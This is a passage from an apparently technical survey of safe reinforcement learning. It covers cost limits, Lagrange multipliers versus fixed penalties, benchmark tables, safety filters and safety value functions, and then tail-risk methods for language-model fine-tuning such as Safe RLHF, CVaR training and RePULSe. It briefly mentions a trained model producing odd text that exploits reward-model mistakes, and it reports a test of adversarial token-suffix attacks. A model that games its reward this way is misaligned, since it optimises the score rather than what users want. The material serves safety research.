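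They tested the method on Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks with separate signals for reward and cost. Its developers used a cost limit of 25 in their evaluations, and most later papers do too. In the task CarGoal1, a car collects reward by reaching goals and incurs cost in hazardous areas. The table shows how four versions of the algorithm performed after training, each with 5 training runs and 1,000 test runs per policy.

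| What the algorithm limits | Budget in the state | Return | Average cost | Runs above 25 | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | No | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average cost | Yes, same in every run | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Excess over budget | Yes, same in every run | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Excess over budget | Yes, varied in training | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

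The plain Lagrangian method in the first row met the limit on average, but nearly three in ten runs exceeded it, typically by a wide margin. Adding the budget to the state did not help by itself. Limiting the excess helped, and the average excess fell from about 6.7 in the first row to 0.6 in the last.

Some of that improvement comes from the last version's lower average cost, which was 11.0. A plain Lagrangian method with a stricter limit would also have fewer runs above 25. The excess limit also did not hold exactly, because it requires an average excess of practically zero and 9.4% of runs still went over 25. The benchmark ranks methods by return once their average cost is below 25, and by that rule the plain Lagrangian version was better on this task.

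### The case for limits over fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that deep learning should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They define a fixed penalty as the quantity to be limited, multiplied by a constant weight and added to the main objective. They give three arguments against this approach.

One problem with a fixed penalty is that the right weight may not exist. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, a program minimises cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5 (they treat any limit between 0 and 1). The solution is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5 and cos x is 0.87. With a fixed penalty, the program minimises cos x + c sin x. For c below 1, the answer is π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. For c above 1, it is 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x is at its highest. At c = 1 these two extremes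 tie, and the wanted solution is worse than both. The robot's case is milder, because its 10% policy at least ties for best at the threshold. Ramirez and colleagues' more favourable result for convex problems also allows such a tie unless the objective is strictly convex.

The second argument is that penalties take more work to set, because designers can state a limit directly but have to search for the weight that achieves it. Finding a penalty weight that made a neural network use half of its parameters took seven complete training runs, whereas earlier work had done it in one run with a multiplier. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of that target. With a multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid did. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier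 and 74% with the penalty weight that came closest to the target.

The classifier comparison favours multipliers partly because the grid was coarse. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between weights of 1 and 2.15 might well have found a good penalty. Designers can calculate the threshold directly for the delivery robot, but rarely for a neural network.

Their third argument is about accountability. A developer can describe lowering a penalty weight as routine tuning, even though it relaxes the safety requirement just as raising a limit would. A stated limit can be checked, reported and contested. Designers can partly answer this objection by publishing an indifference point along with the penalty.

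#### What supporters of limits concede

Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences that designers are willing to trade off, and cases without a clear threshold. They also accept that fixed penalties are simple and often good enough, and that a limit met on training data may not hold on new data. Multiplier methods can oscillate or diverge. In the cosine example, the basic method does not converge. It needs a damped update, which responds to changes in the violation as well as to its size but adds more settings to tune.

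The paper's experiments cover classification, network pruning and the cosine example, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the cost changes with the states the policy visits, and measuring it can mean letting accidents happen.

#### Evidence for penalties

In two sets of experiments described earlier, penalties prevented more violations than methods that adjust the weight on safety or limit a separate cost. Yun and colleagues used a high fixed penalty, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues used a learned one.

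Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, combined a penalty with a record of the cost so far. A run that stays within its allowance receives no penalty. A run that exceeds it loses λ times its whole cost. They prove that a large enough λ keeps the probability of exceeding the allowance below any chosen level p. It is sufficient that

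λ ≥ (best return with no limit − best return with no run over the limit) / (p × allowance)

For the robot, with p at 1 in 10,000 and an allowance just below one collision, this gives (89.9 − 70)/0.0001, or about 199,000, which is ten times the threshold penalty. It meets the limit, but it does so by keeping the robot out of the yard.

Jiang and colleagues tested their method on an 8-by-8 grid with pits, where the average cost was not to exceed 2. Both of their algorithms met the limit after about 1,000 episodes. One competing constrained method earned more reward but had over twice the permitted cost, and another was slower and also failed to meet the limit. They started the penalty high and reduced it by 5% at a time while recent runs stayed within the limit, but they had to tune its starting value and lower bound for each environment.

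These results contradict the case for limits less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues' penalty depends on a stated allowance, and Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exclude penalties on violations from their criticism. In the other two comparisons, the aim was no violations, or as few as possible. If some policy can avoid harm completely, a large enough fixed penalty singles out such policies, as the theorem on safe value functions shows for deterministic systems.

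A multiplier is at a disadvantage when the limit is zero. The measured cost can never be below zero, so the multiplier λ can only rise, and the method amounts to a penalty that starts too low and grows after each violation. Starting with a high penalty avoids those early violations. Moghimi and Ávila Pires allow a small positive excess in their update, partly so that λ can come down again.

The case for a limit is therefore strongest when the requirement permits some harm, such as one collision in 10,000 trips. None of these experiments shows a fixed penalty per collision achieving a chosen rate like this, and for the robot no such penalty exists. When the requirement is no avoidable harm, a large penalty is simpler and may work better.

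### Recent benchmark results

In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) compared 12 methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with the usual cost limit of 25. Five tasks reward simulated bodies for moving forward and attach a cost to excessive speed. The other four reward cars or simpler robots for reaching goals or buttons and attach a cost to unsafe areas.

Their own method avoids waiting for λ to build up over many rounds by adding a correction to it when the cost exceeds the limit. The correction is proportional to the current excess, but smaller where a slight change in the policy would change the cost a lot, since a large correction there could overshoot. It is zero when the policy is within its limit, so it does not change the solutions of the original problem.

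The table shows five of the methods. The PID method is a multiplier method that also responds to the trend in the excess. IPO and EPO are penalty methods that use the stated limit. Each pair of figures gives the return and then the cost.

| Method | CarGoal | PointGoal | Humanoid | Tasks with average cost above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian) | 27.70 / 26.8 | 21.78 / 22.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 4 of 9 |
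| PID multiplier | 6.23 / 24.6 | 6.36 / 25.1 | 6,417 / 26.4 | 4 of 9 |
| IPO | 27.41 / 27.1 | 23.35 / 27.5 | 6,270 / 30.4 | 8 of 9 |
| EPO | 25.05 / 25.2 | 20.19 / 24.6 | 5,746 / 13.1 | 1 of 9 |
| CSPO | 27.11 / 24.0 | 23.79 / 23.7 | 6,497 / 18.0 | 0 of 9 |

Many of the violations are tiny, and a cost of 25.2 is not meaningfully different from the limit of 25. Larger violations matter more, such as the basic multiplier's cost of 30.5 on the swimming task. FOCOPS, the method with an approximate bound on its violations, ended above 25 on at least four tasks, with costs of about 31 on both CarGoal and PointGoal.

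The comparison doesn't settle whether penalties or multipliers are better. IPO exceeded the limit on nearly every task. EPO stayed within it more often than the basic multiplier but earned less on seven of the nine tasks. On the two goal tasks, the PID multiplier missed most of the reward that the other methods earned. On most tasks, CSPO had the highest return of the methods that stayed within the limit, but on HalfCheetah it earned 2,008 with a cost of 15.5, while FOCOPS earned 2,871 with a cost of 20.3. CSPO's designers also chose a different correction strength for each of the two families of tasks.

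All these figures are averages over the last 100 rounds of five training runs, so a cost of 24 means that the limit held on average near the end, but it doesn't show how many individual runs exceeded it. Belouadah and colleagues also tracked violations after the first 30% of training. CSPO, the method with the best final results, still exceeded the limit at times. On the three tasks where they analysed recovery in detail, it took about 2 to 7 rounds on average to return below the limit.

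Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that their method beat every baseline on all 16 navigation tasks when measured after training. On CarGoal1, its return was 33.3. The best earlier results they found within the limit were 29.1 for a method that learns a model of the environment and 22.1 for a method without a model that ends a run as soon as it breaks the limit. But their plain Lagrangian version, which used the same learning setup, had a return of 36.7 and also stayed within the limit. On this task, the advantage over older methods therefore seems to come mostly from better learning rather than from a better kind of limit.

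### Choosing the limit

Designers who set a limit don't have to choose C, but the limit still implies a judgement about how bad an unsafe outcome is, and the multiplier shows what that judgement is. In the robot example, preventing one collision loses 19,900 points through slower deliveries. If the average collision does 100,000 points' worth of harm, the cap of one in 10,000 is too lenient, since each permitted crossing saves 19.9 points and causes 100 points of expected harm. If the average collision does only 5,000 points' worth, the cap is too strict, since it forces the robot to go round the yard on nine trips in ten when crossing would be better on average. Designers who can estimate the harm can compare it with the final multiplier.

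A fixed penalty and a fixed limit also have different effects when conditions change. Suppose roadworks add 20 minutes to the long route, which lowers its return to 50. With a penalty of 25,000, the robot starts crossing the yard on every trip, and collisions rise from none to 1 in 1,000 trips. With the cap, it still crosses on 10% of trips, and the implied penalty for a collision rises to 39,900.

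Under a fixed limit, better sensors can make deliveries faster without making people safer. If they reduce the risk of a crossing to 1 in 10,000, the robot can cross the yard on every trip and stay within its limit. Its return rises to 89.99, but the people in the yard face as many collisions as before. Designers who want some of the improvement to go toward safety have to lower the limit as the technology improves, or add a penalty alongside it.

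When there are several kinds of harm, designers also have to decide how to divide the allowance among them. Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave a simulated car separate budgets for entering hazardous areas, touching vases and setting vases in motion. With all three budgets at zero, the car achieved practically nothing (a return of −0.33) and still had a total cost of 4.3. Raising only the budget for setting vases in motion to 25 increased the return to 6.58, while raising only the budget for hazardous areas to 25 increased it to 2.36. Designers can learn from such comparisons how much reward each allowance brings, but not which harm is more acceptable.

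Some limits are impossible to meet. In the variant where a forklift hits the parked robot 1 time in 20,000, no policy can keep collisions below 1 in 100,000. The multiplier then keeps growing, which Ramirez and colleagues treat as a useful warning. The designers have to accept more risk, change the yard or withdraw the robot.

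## Learning without entering unsafe states

A penalty, a risk measure or a limit on harm affects learning only after the program has recorded some harm. Simulated harm does no damage, but a robot learning in a real yard has to hit people before it learns to avoid them. Designers can instead restrict the robot to actions that safe data supports, stop it just before an unsafe action, or train a separate value function on how close it comes to harm. All of these methods need information that ordinary Q-learning doesn't, such as a controller known to be safe or a model of how the robot moves.

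### Learning only from safe actions

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) assumes that the behaviour policy, which collects the data, never reaches an unsafe state. This policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the program to compare them. Designers can build it from a trusted controller or train a network to imitate recorded safe runs. If the assumption holds, any policy that takes only actions the behaviour policy sometimes takes in the same state is also safe, because it can't reach any new states.

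Ordinary Q-learning doesn't stay within those actions. If the data contains no trips through the yard, nothing corrects the estimate for the short route. A neural network may rate it highly because it resembles other short routes, and the maximum in the target then selects that error. Lim and colleagues replace the maximum:

target = r + γλ ln Σ π̃(a′ | s′) exp(Q(s′, a′)/λ)

The trained policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to π̃(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where π̃ is the behaviour policy with a small probability η spread evenly over all actions, and λ sets how strongly the learner has to stay close to π̃. This has the same effect as subtracting λ ln(1/p) from the Q-value of an action that has probability p under π̃.

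Suppose the delivery robot's behaviour policy takes the long route on 90% of trips and parks on the rest. With η at 3%, π̃ gives the short route a probability of 1%. If a network's estimate for that route is wrongly 90, ordinary Q-learning also gives the depot a value of 90. With λ = 10, the 1% probability lowers the short route's score by 46 points, and the depot's value is 69.6, close to the long route's 70.

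The trained policy would still cross the yard on 7.7% of trips, because the smoothing gives every action some probability. Lim and colleagues point out that this doesn't affect safety during data collection, since the unsmoothed policy selects the actions. After training, designers themselves would have to exclude the unsupported actions.

Like the ordinary Bellman equation, the new equation has exactly one solution, but the learned values are expected returns minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy.

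#### Results on two small tasks

Lim and colleagues tested the method on FrozenLake, a 4-by-4 grid with holes, where the agent earns 1 point at the goal and loses nothing for falling in. They trained their method and ordinary Q-learning from the same safe behaviour policy, and both did better than that policy. Their method learned faster than Q-learning and varied less between its five training runs. Ordinary Q-learning overestimated the values of squares near the holes, which it had never entered.

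The other task was balancing a pole on a cart, with angles above 9 degrees counted as unsafe. In the versions with two possible actions, the new method reached the best possible score of 500, while most of the established methods were unstable or failed to learn. Its policies also had the smallest average maximum angle among those that reached the full score. In the two most restricted versions, it earned low returns, which Lim and colleagues attribute to a poor estimate of the behaviour policy. Some other methods did better there because they extrapolated beyond the data.

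### Charging the learner for interventions

A safe backup policy can also supervise a learner that is free to propose anything. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compare each proposed action with what the backup would do. Let Q̄(s, a) be the estimated probability of later harm, discounted for delay, if the learner takes action a and the backup takes over afterwards. The backup intervenes when

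Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η

where μ is the backup policy and η is now a threshold of zero or more. Using the difference matters in states where even the backup is likely to fail. A rule based on Q̄(s, a) alone would block every action there, although blocking wouldn't help.

For the learner, an intervention ends the run and subtracts a charge. Wagener and colleagues prove that any charge above zero makes every optimal policy avoid interventions completely. The argument compares two policies:

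1. Take a policy that sometimes triggers an intervention. Wherever it proposes a forbidden action, substitute an allowed one.
2. Until the first intervention, both versions earn the same rewards.
3. The original version then pays the charge and earns nothing more. The new version pays no charge and goes on earning rewards of at least zero.

The new version is strictly better, however small the penalty, so the original can't be optimal. In the earlier bounds, the penalty had to grow with the delay between a mistake and the harm because the agent could collect reward in the meantime, but here the run ends at the mistake.

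#### Conditions on the charge

Every state must have at least one allowed action, a condition that Wagener and colleagues call "partial". When η is zero or more, this condition holds automatically if the backup chooses from the same actions as the learner, because the action with the lowest Q̄ can't be worse than the backup's own choice. The condition can fail if the backup is an emergency brake that the learner can't use.

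In their counterexample, an agent can either move to a dead end for no reward or earn 1 point by moving to a state where the rule forbids every action. The second path is worth 1 − γ × charge, so at γ = 0.9 the agent takes it unless the charge exceeds 1.11. If the forbidden state is 50 steps away, the charge has to exceed 194 to deter the agent. With a smaller charge and no backup, the agent would always end up in the unsafe state.

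Rewards must also be at least zero, but the delivery robot loses 1 point a minute. Suppose it is driving back empty with 20 minutes to go. It would lose 20 points by finishing the trip but only 1 by triggering an intervention with a penalty of 1, so the penalty has to be above 20.

The size of the penalty also matters when training stops short of the optimum. If a policy's return in the altered problem is ε below the best possible, removing the backup raises its discounted probability of harm by at most ε/penalty. With ε at 0.1, a penalty of 1 limits the increase to 10 percentage points, while a penalty of 0.01 gives no useful limit.

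Keeping training safe can also reduce the final return. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of 1, the trained policy's return can be up to 2P/(1 − γ) + ε lower than any other policy's, where P is the discounted probability that the other policy would trigger an intervention. At γ = 0.99 and P = 1%, the first term is 2, compared with a maximum possible return of 100.

#### Safe in training, unsafe afterwards

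Wagener and colleagues tested the method on a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, with a limit on how high or low one part of its body could go. The method led to orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than three methods based on average cost limits.

One intervention rule that looked only one step ahead prevented every violation during training, but the finished policy was consistently unsafe without it. This is probably because the rule sometimes intervened when no allowed action was left, as in the counterexample. Rules that looked 16 steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe on their own. The absence of violations during training is therefore poor evidence that a policy will be safe once the intervention rule is removed.

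### Recording the worst margin

A sum of rewards lets good steps make up for bad ones. Designers can prevent this by having the agent learn a separate safety value from a margin function, l(s), which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the delivery robot, l could be the distance to the nearest person minus half a metre. A path's value is the smallest margin along it. A state's safety value is the highest path value that any policy can achieve from that state.

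Suppose one path has margins of 3, 2, −0.5, 3 and 3 metres, where the negative margin means a collision, and another has a margin of 1 metre at all five points. The margins sum to 10.5 and 5, so a learner that adds them prefers the path with the collision. A learner that compares the worst margins prefers the other path, because 1 is greater than −0.5.

For a system without randomness, the safety value satisfies V(s) = min{ l(s), max V(s′) }, where the maximum runs over the available actions. This equation can have several solutions. If a robot can stay where it is, for example, any value at or below l(s) can satisfy it. Jaime Fisac and colleagues published a discounted version in 2019 that has only one:

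V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max V(s′) }

We can interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the run ends now. If it does, the current margin is the worst one left. A form of Q-learning can learn this value by using the right-hand side as its target.

Neither term on the right can exceed its share of the margin l(s), so V(s) cannot exceed l(s). If the margin is −0.5, the value is at most −0.5, even if the best next state has a value of 1,000. The task reward doesn't appear in the equation, so no number of deliveries can offset a collision. A program can then use the safety value as a filter that lets the robot pursue its deliveries while the chosen action has a positive value and switches to the safest action otherwise.

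The margin provides information at every step, including near misses. But to learn that a particular state leads to a collision, the program still needs either a model or runs that end in a collision, so it is usually trained in a simulator.

#### What discounting does to the boundary

With exact probabilities and margins, the states where the undiscounted value is not negative form the viability kernel, the set of states from which the robot can stay safe forever. The discounted value is never lower than the undiscounted one, so the robot can't stay safe forever from a state where the discounted value is negative, but a positive discounted value doesn't guarantee safety.

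Suppose a collision with a margin of −0.5 is already unavoidable, and the margin stays at 3 until it happens. At γ = 0.99, the value n steps before the collision is 3 − 3.5 × 0.99ⁿ. This value is positive 16 or more steps before the collision, so a filter would wrongly let the robot continue. At γ = 0.999, the same error occurs only at 155 or more steps. Fisac and colleagues therefore raise γ towards 1 during training.

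When transitions are random, the designer must also decide how to combine the possible next states, and the options are the same as for returns. Averaging over them gives little weight to a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, while using the worst one keeps the robot out of the yard altogether. Neither option lets the designer specify a tolerance such as one collision in 10,000 trips.

### When corrected actions look alike

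A filter can also replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one and let the run continue. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyse a side effect they call action aliasing. The filter maps several unsafe actions to the same safe one, so they lead to the same next state and reward and have the same Q-value.

Suppose the filter limits the delivery robot to 0.5 metres per second near people. Driving at that speed is worth 8 points, and the best speed, 0.3, is worth 10.

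| Proposed speed (m/s) | Executed speed (m/s) | Q-value | Q-value with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 8 | 5.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 8 | 7.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 | 10 |

Many algorithms improve a policy by changing its action slightly to raise the Q-value. At a proposed speed of 2.0, every nearby proposal has the same Q-value of 8, so no small change raises it and the policy never reaches the better speed.

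The last column subtracts the squared size of the correction, multiplied by a weight w of 1. Proposals closer to the limit now score higher, which rewards the policy for slowing down until it reaches 0.5. Below that speed the filter no longer intervenes, and the ordinary values lead the policy to 0.3. In principle the penalty doesn't change the best behaviour, because the learner can always avoid it by proposing the corrected action itself.

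#### Inside or outside the policy

Most designers treat the filter as part of the environment, so the learner must learn its effects from data. Aliasing then depends on how accurate the Q-values are, and an imperfect network may still have a useful slope where the true values are flat. Designers can also build the filter into the policy and calculate how each change in the proposed action affects the executed action. This effect is zero for changes that the filter cancels out, however inaccurate the Q-values are.

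Markgraf and colleagues compared the external and built-in filters on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, steering round obstacles and managing a building's energy use. With TD3, an algorithm that learns deterministic policies, the external filter did clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where results were similar. Penalising corrections during training with the built-in filter removed most of the difference. With the better version chosen for each task, the built-in filter then matched or beat an external filter with a penalty, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

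The penalty doesn't always help. With A2C, an algorithm whose policies randomise, it improved results on the pendulum and drone tasks but slightly worsened them on the obstacle task. The shortest path in that task runs close to the obstacles, where a policy with random variation often proposes unsafe actions and is penalised for them. Large penalty weights also reduced performance considerably on the pendulum task.

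#### Dependence on the filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied filters of this kind on simulated and real drones in *Safety Filtering While Training*. A drone trained without the filter and then fitted with one tends to repeatedly attempt actions that the filter must correct, which makes the flight jerky. Training with the filter, while also penalising corrections and starting each run from a state that the filter can keep safe, prevented violations during training and made the final flights smoother.

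They warn that the learner may come to depend on the filter and do badly without it. Penalising the learner when the filter corrects it reduces this dependence but doesn't guarantee that every action it proposes will be safe, so their drones keep the filter after training.

### When the inputs are wrong

Safe data can be misleading when outcomes are random. Suppose human operators drove the robot through the yard 10,000 times, and an engineer deleted the ten trips that ended in collisions to make the dataset safe. The remaining trips all return 90, regardless of the penalty C. If the data contains equal numbers of short and long trips and λ is 10, a robot trained with Safe-Support Q-Learning will cross the yard on 88% of trips. The method can't detect the mistake because the collisions are no longer in the data. The pole-balancing task avoids this problem because its physics isn't random,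 so an action that was safe once is safe again from the same state.

Errors in an intervention rule usually come from the model that predicts what the backup can achieve. Wagener and colleagues tested a rule whose model of a sliding robot used half the robot's true mass. At top speed the real robot needs 2 units of distance to stop, but the model predicts 1, so the backup acts too late. When only actual boundary crossings counted as harm, violations accumulated during training and learning became unstable. Counting states near the boundary as partly harmful led to far fewer violations, because the extra distance made up for some of the model's error.

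Their safety bound has the same sensitivity. If Q̄ falls short of a cautious estimate by up to σ at each step, the probability of harm can rise by up to σ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 per step can add up to 10 percentage points to that probability.

The filters that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used allow for some error by planning for every disturbance within a stated range. The guarantee no longer holds if the real disturbances are larger, as when ice doubles the robot's stopping distance. If the range is too wide, the filters may reject useful actions or find no safe plan.

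A margin function can cover the wrong hazards or have the wrong scale. If it measures only the distance to people, the safety value doesn't account for a forklift. Scale matters because the safety value is discounted. In the example of an unavoidable collision, with a margin of 30 metres instead of 3, the value is still positive just 2 steps before impact. Capping the margin at 0.5 moves that point back to 69 steps before impact. The capped margin is the same whether the robot passes someone at 2 metres or at 20, but the safety value now reflects the danger while the robot still has time to brake.

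## Penalties and tail risk in language model training

Chatbots run on language models, programs that write text by predicting what comes next. Developers use reinforcement learning to make the answers more useful and less harmful. As with the delivery robot's collisions, harmful answers can be rare, and the model learns little from answers it never produces during training.

### A language model as a policy

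The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible next token. Adding a given token to a given state always leads to the same next state, so unlike in the yard, chance enters only through the prompts and the model's random choice of tokens.

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers usually learn one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. The standard formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

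1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the score. A lead of 2 points means that about 88% of people would choose A. The reward model scores only the finished answer, and the tokens before the end earn nothing.

Training on this score alone can produce odd text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model π moves away from the original model π₀:

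r(answer) − b log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(answer) × exp(r(answer)/b). So if the original model sometimes gives a harmful answer, no finite score can reduce that answer's probability to zero.

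### How an average hides a rare harmful answer

Suppose a model gives 1 harmful answer in 10,000. The reward model scores that answer −10 and every other answer +1. The average reward is 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 10 = 0.9989, only 0.0011 lower than if the model were never harmful. A service that answers a billion prompts would still give 100,000 harmful answers.

If ordinary scores vary by about 1 point, an evaluator needs about 3.3 million answers before the drop in the average score equals two standard errors. A trivial improvement elsewhere can also hide the drop. If a new version gives twice as many harmful answers but is slightly more polite, so that its usual score rises to 1.002, its average still rises to 0.9998.

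The difference is easier to see in the average over the worst answers (CVaR):

| Answers included in the average | No harmful answers | 1 harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.9989 |
| Worst 20% | 1 | 0.9945 |
| Worst 1% | 1 | 0.89 |
| Worst 0.1% | 1 | −0.1 |
| Worst 0.01% | 1 | −10 |

The best policy can make a harmful answer much rarer even when the harm has little effect on the average score. With b = 2 and an original rate of 1 in 10,000, the best policy gives a harmful answer about once in 2.4 million answers. If the score for harm were −20 instead of −10, the rate would be about 1 in 360 million. The delivery robot switched routes abruptly at a penalty of 19,900, whereas with the KL penalty the language model's best policy becomes safer gradually as the score for harm falls. But training has to find that policy from samples, and few of them are harmful.

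### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

When a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. An annotator who can pick only one better answer has to weigh helpfulness against harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) avoided this by having annotators judge the two separately. Annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

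One network learned a helpfulness score r from these judgements, and another learned a cost c, which is above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. The training objective uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, the adjustable price of cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes it as the average of

r − λ(c − d)

where d is the limit on average cost. Suppose the detailed answer has a helpfulness of 3 and a cost of 4, and the refusal has −1 and −3. The refusal scores higher once λ passes about 0.57. Once the average cost falls below the limit, λ comes down and the pressure to refuse eases.

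Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Starting in the second round, they added prompts that researchers had used to provoke harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the final model significantly more helpful and less harmful than the original. Dai and colleagues report that the adjustable multiplier handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better than a fixed weight did.

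The original goal was for every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so the training method limits the average cost instead, which allows safe answers to offset harmful ones. If a safe answer costs −1 and a harmful one +10, a model can meet a limit of zero while giving 1 harmful answer in 11. To allow only 1 in 10,000, the limit would have to be −0.9989, and small changes in the cost of safe answers would then affect the average more than the harmful answers do. A cost of 1 for harm and 0 for everything else, like the robot's collision cost, avoids both problems.

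Later methods have changed the kind of limit or the stage at which it applies. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

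### Training on the worst answers

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, also object to averaging because good answers can offset toxic ones. Their method maximises CVaR and needs only one reward model. Training starts from a model that has already learned from positive examples. Early on, the method uses every answer in a batch so that the model can learn from successes. It then gradually discards the higher-scoring answers until only the worst fraction is left.

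The experiments used GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The models had to finish film reviews positively and finish passages from two toxicity datasets without toxic language. In the GPT-2 experiments on the reviews and one of the toxicity datasets, the risk-averse model scored higher than one trained with ordinary RLHF, particularly on the most negative or toxic prompts.

The scores call for some caution because the scoring network measures how positive the text is and does not penalize contradictions. One prompt describes a film as awful and its plot as stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved", which scored 0.69, while the ordinary model's continuation scored −1.50.

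### Searching for low-scoring answers

Training on the worst answers still depends on the model producing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers an answer's probability only when the model samples that answer. In one of Zhao and colleagues' set-ups, the model produces 80,000 answers in each pass through the training data. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, about eight of these are harmful. At 1 in a million, a harmful answer appears about once in 12 passes, and the comparison methods ran for only four passes.

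Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to write answers that score badly but that the main model might still give. The target probability of each answer is proportional to

π(answer) × exp(−βr(answer))

The entropic risk measure uses these same exponential weights. In the example with scores of −10 and +1, setting β to 1 multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by about 60,000. About six in seven answers from the target distribution are then harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 from the main model.

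Each round of training works as follows:

1. The second model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The program updates the second model to bring it closer to the target.
3. It weights the answers by importance sampling, to correct for the remaining difference from the target.
4. It lowers the main model's probability of giving the weighted answers.
5. It adds an ordinary reinforcement learning update, based on the main model's own answers, to keep the average score high.

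The target changes as the main model learns, so the second model has to keep finding new failures.

Zhao and colleagues first applied an ordinary reinforcement learning update to the bad answers. This failed because the update raises the probability of answers that score above their group's average. When nearly the whole group is bad, the model learns to give answers that are bad but not the worst. The researchers therefore lower the probability of all the weighted answers.

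#### Results

The smallest experiment with the RePULSe training method used DistilGPT2, a small model, which wrote at most two tokens after the prompt "This man is a". These answers were short enough to calculate the total probability of swear words exactly. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first, then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

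The larger experiments used these set-ups:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Parameters | 135 million | 1 billion |
| Longest answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Score that counts as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| Test answers per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |

Both models trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them written to provoke harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with two standard algorithms (PPO and REINFORCE), REINFORCE with extra penalties for low scores, and a version of RePULSe without the second model. They plot the rates of bad answers against the average score after the KL penalty, but state no rates in their discussion of the results. RePULSe gave a better trade-off than the alternatives for the larger model, but for the smaller one only where bad answers were rarest.

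The comparison was fair in computing time, since the other methods made twice as many updates to the main model. But 10,000 test answers would contain only about one failure if the true rate is 1 in 10,000. Averaging over five trained models helps, although the experiment still can't measure rates near 1 in a million.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to a prompt so that the model answers badly. RePULSe seemed to make this attack succeed less often, but the test covered only ten prompts.

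RePULSe's advantage probably depends on long training. With a smaller KL penalty, the models took longer to converge, and RePULSe after two passes was well behind the ordinary methods after four. If a model starts out very safe, the second model could have few failures to learn from. A capable second model is also a generator of harmful text that someone could steal or misuse.

### Choosing the risk level after training

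A medical service may need a more cautious model than a fiction-writing tool. With the earlier CVaR method, developers must train a separate model for each level of caution. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes the tail fraction α as an extra input. A small network turns α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's weights. These adjustments add about 1% to the size of the smallest model the researchers tested, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters).

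The method uses the formula for CVaR with a threshold z, and another small network predicts the best threshold for each prompt and level α. Liu and colleagues trained with α set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested levels in between. They used film reviews, prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, and a dataset covering 19 categories of harm. The model wrote 64 answers to each test prompt, and the result was the average score of the worst fraction of those answers.

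On the harm dataset, Pythia-70M had these scores, where higher means less harmful:

| Method | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Original model with the risk level in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
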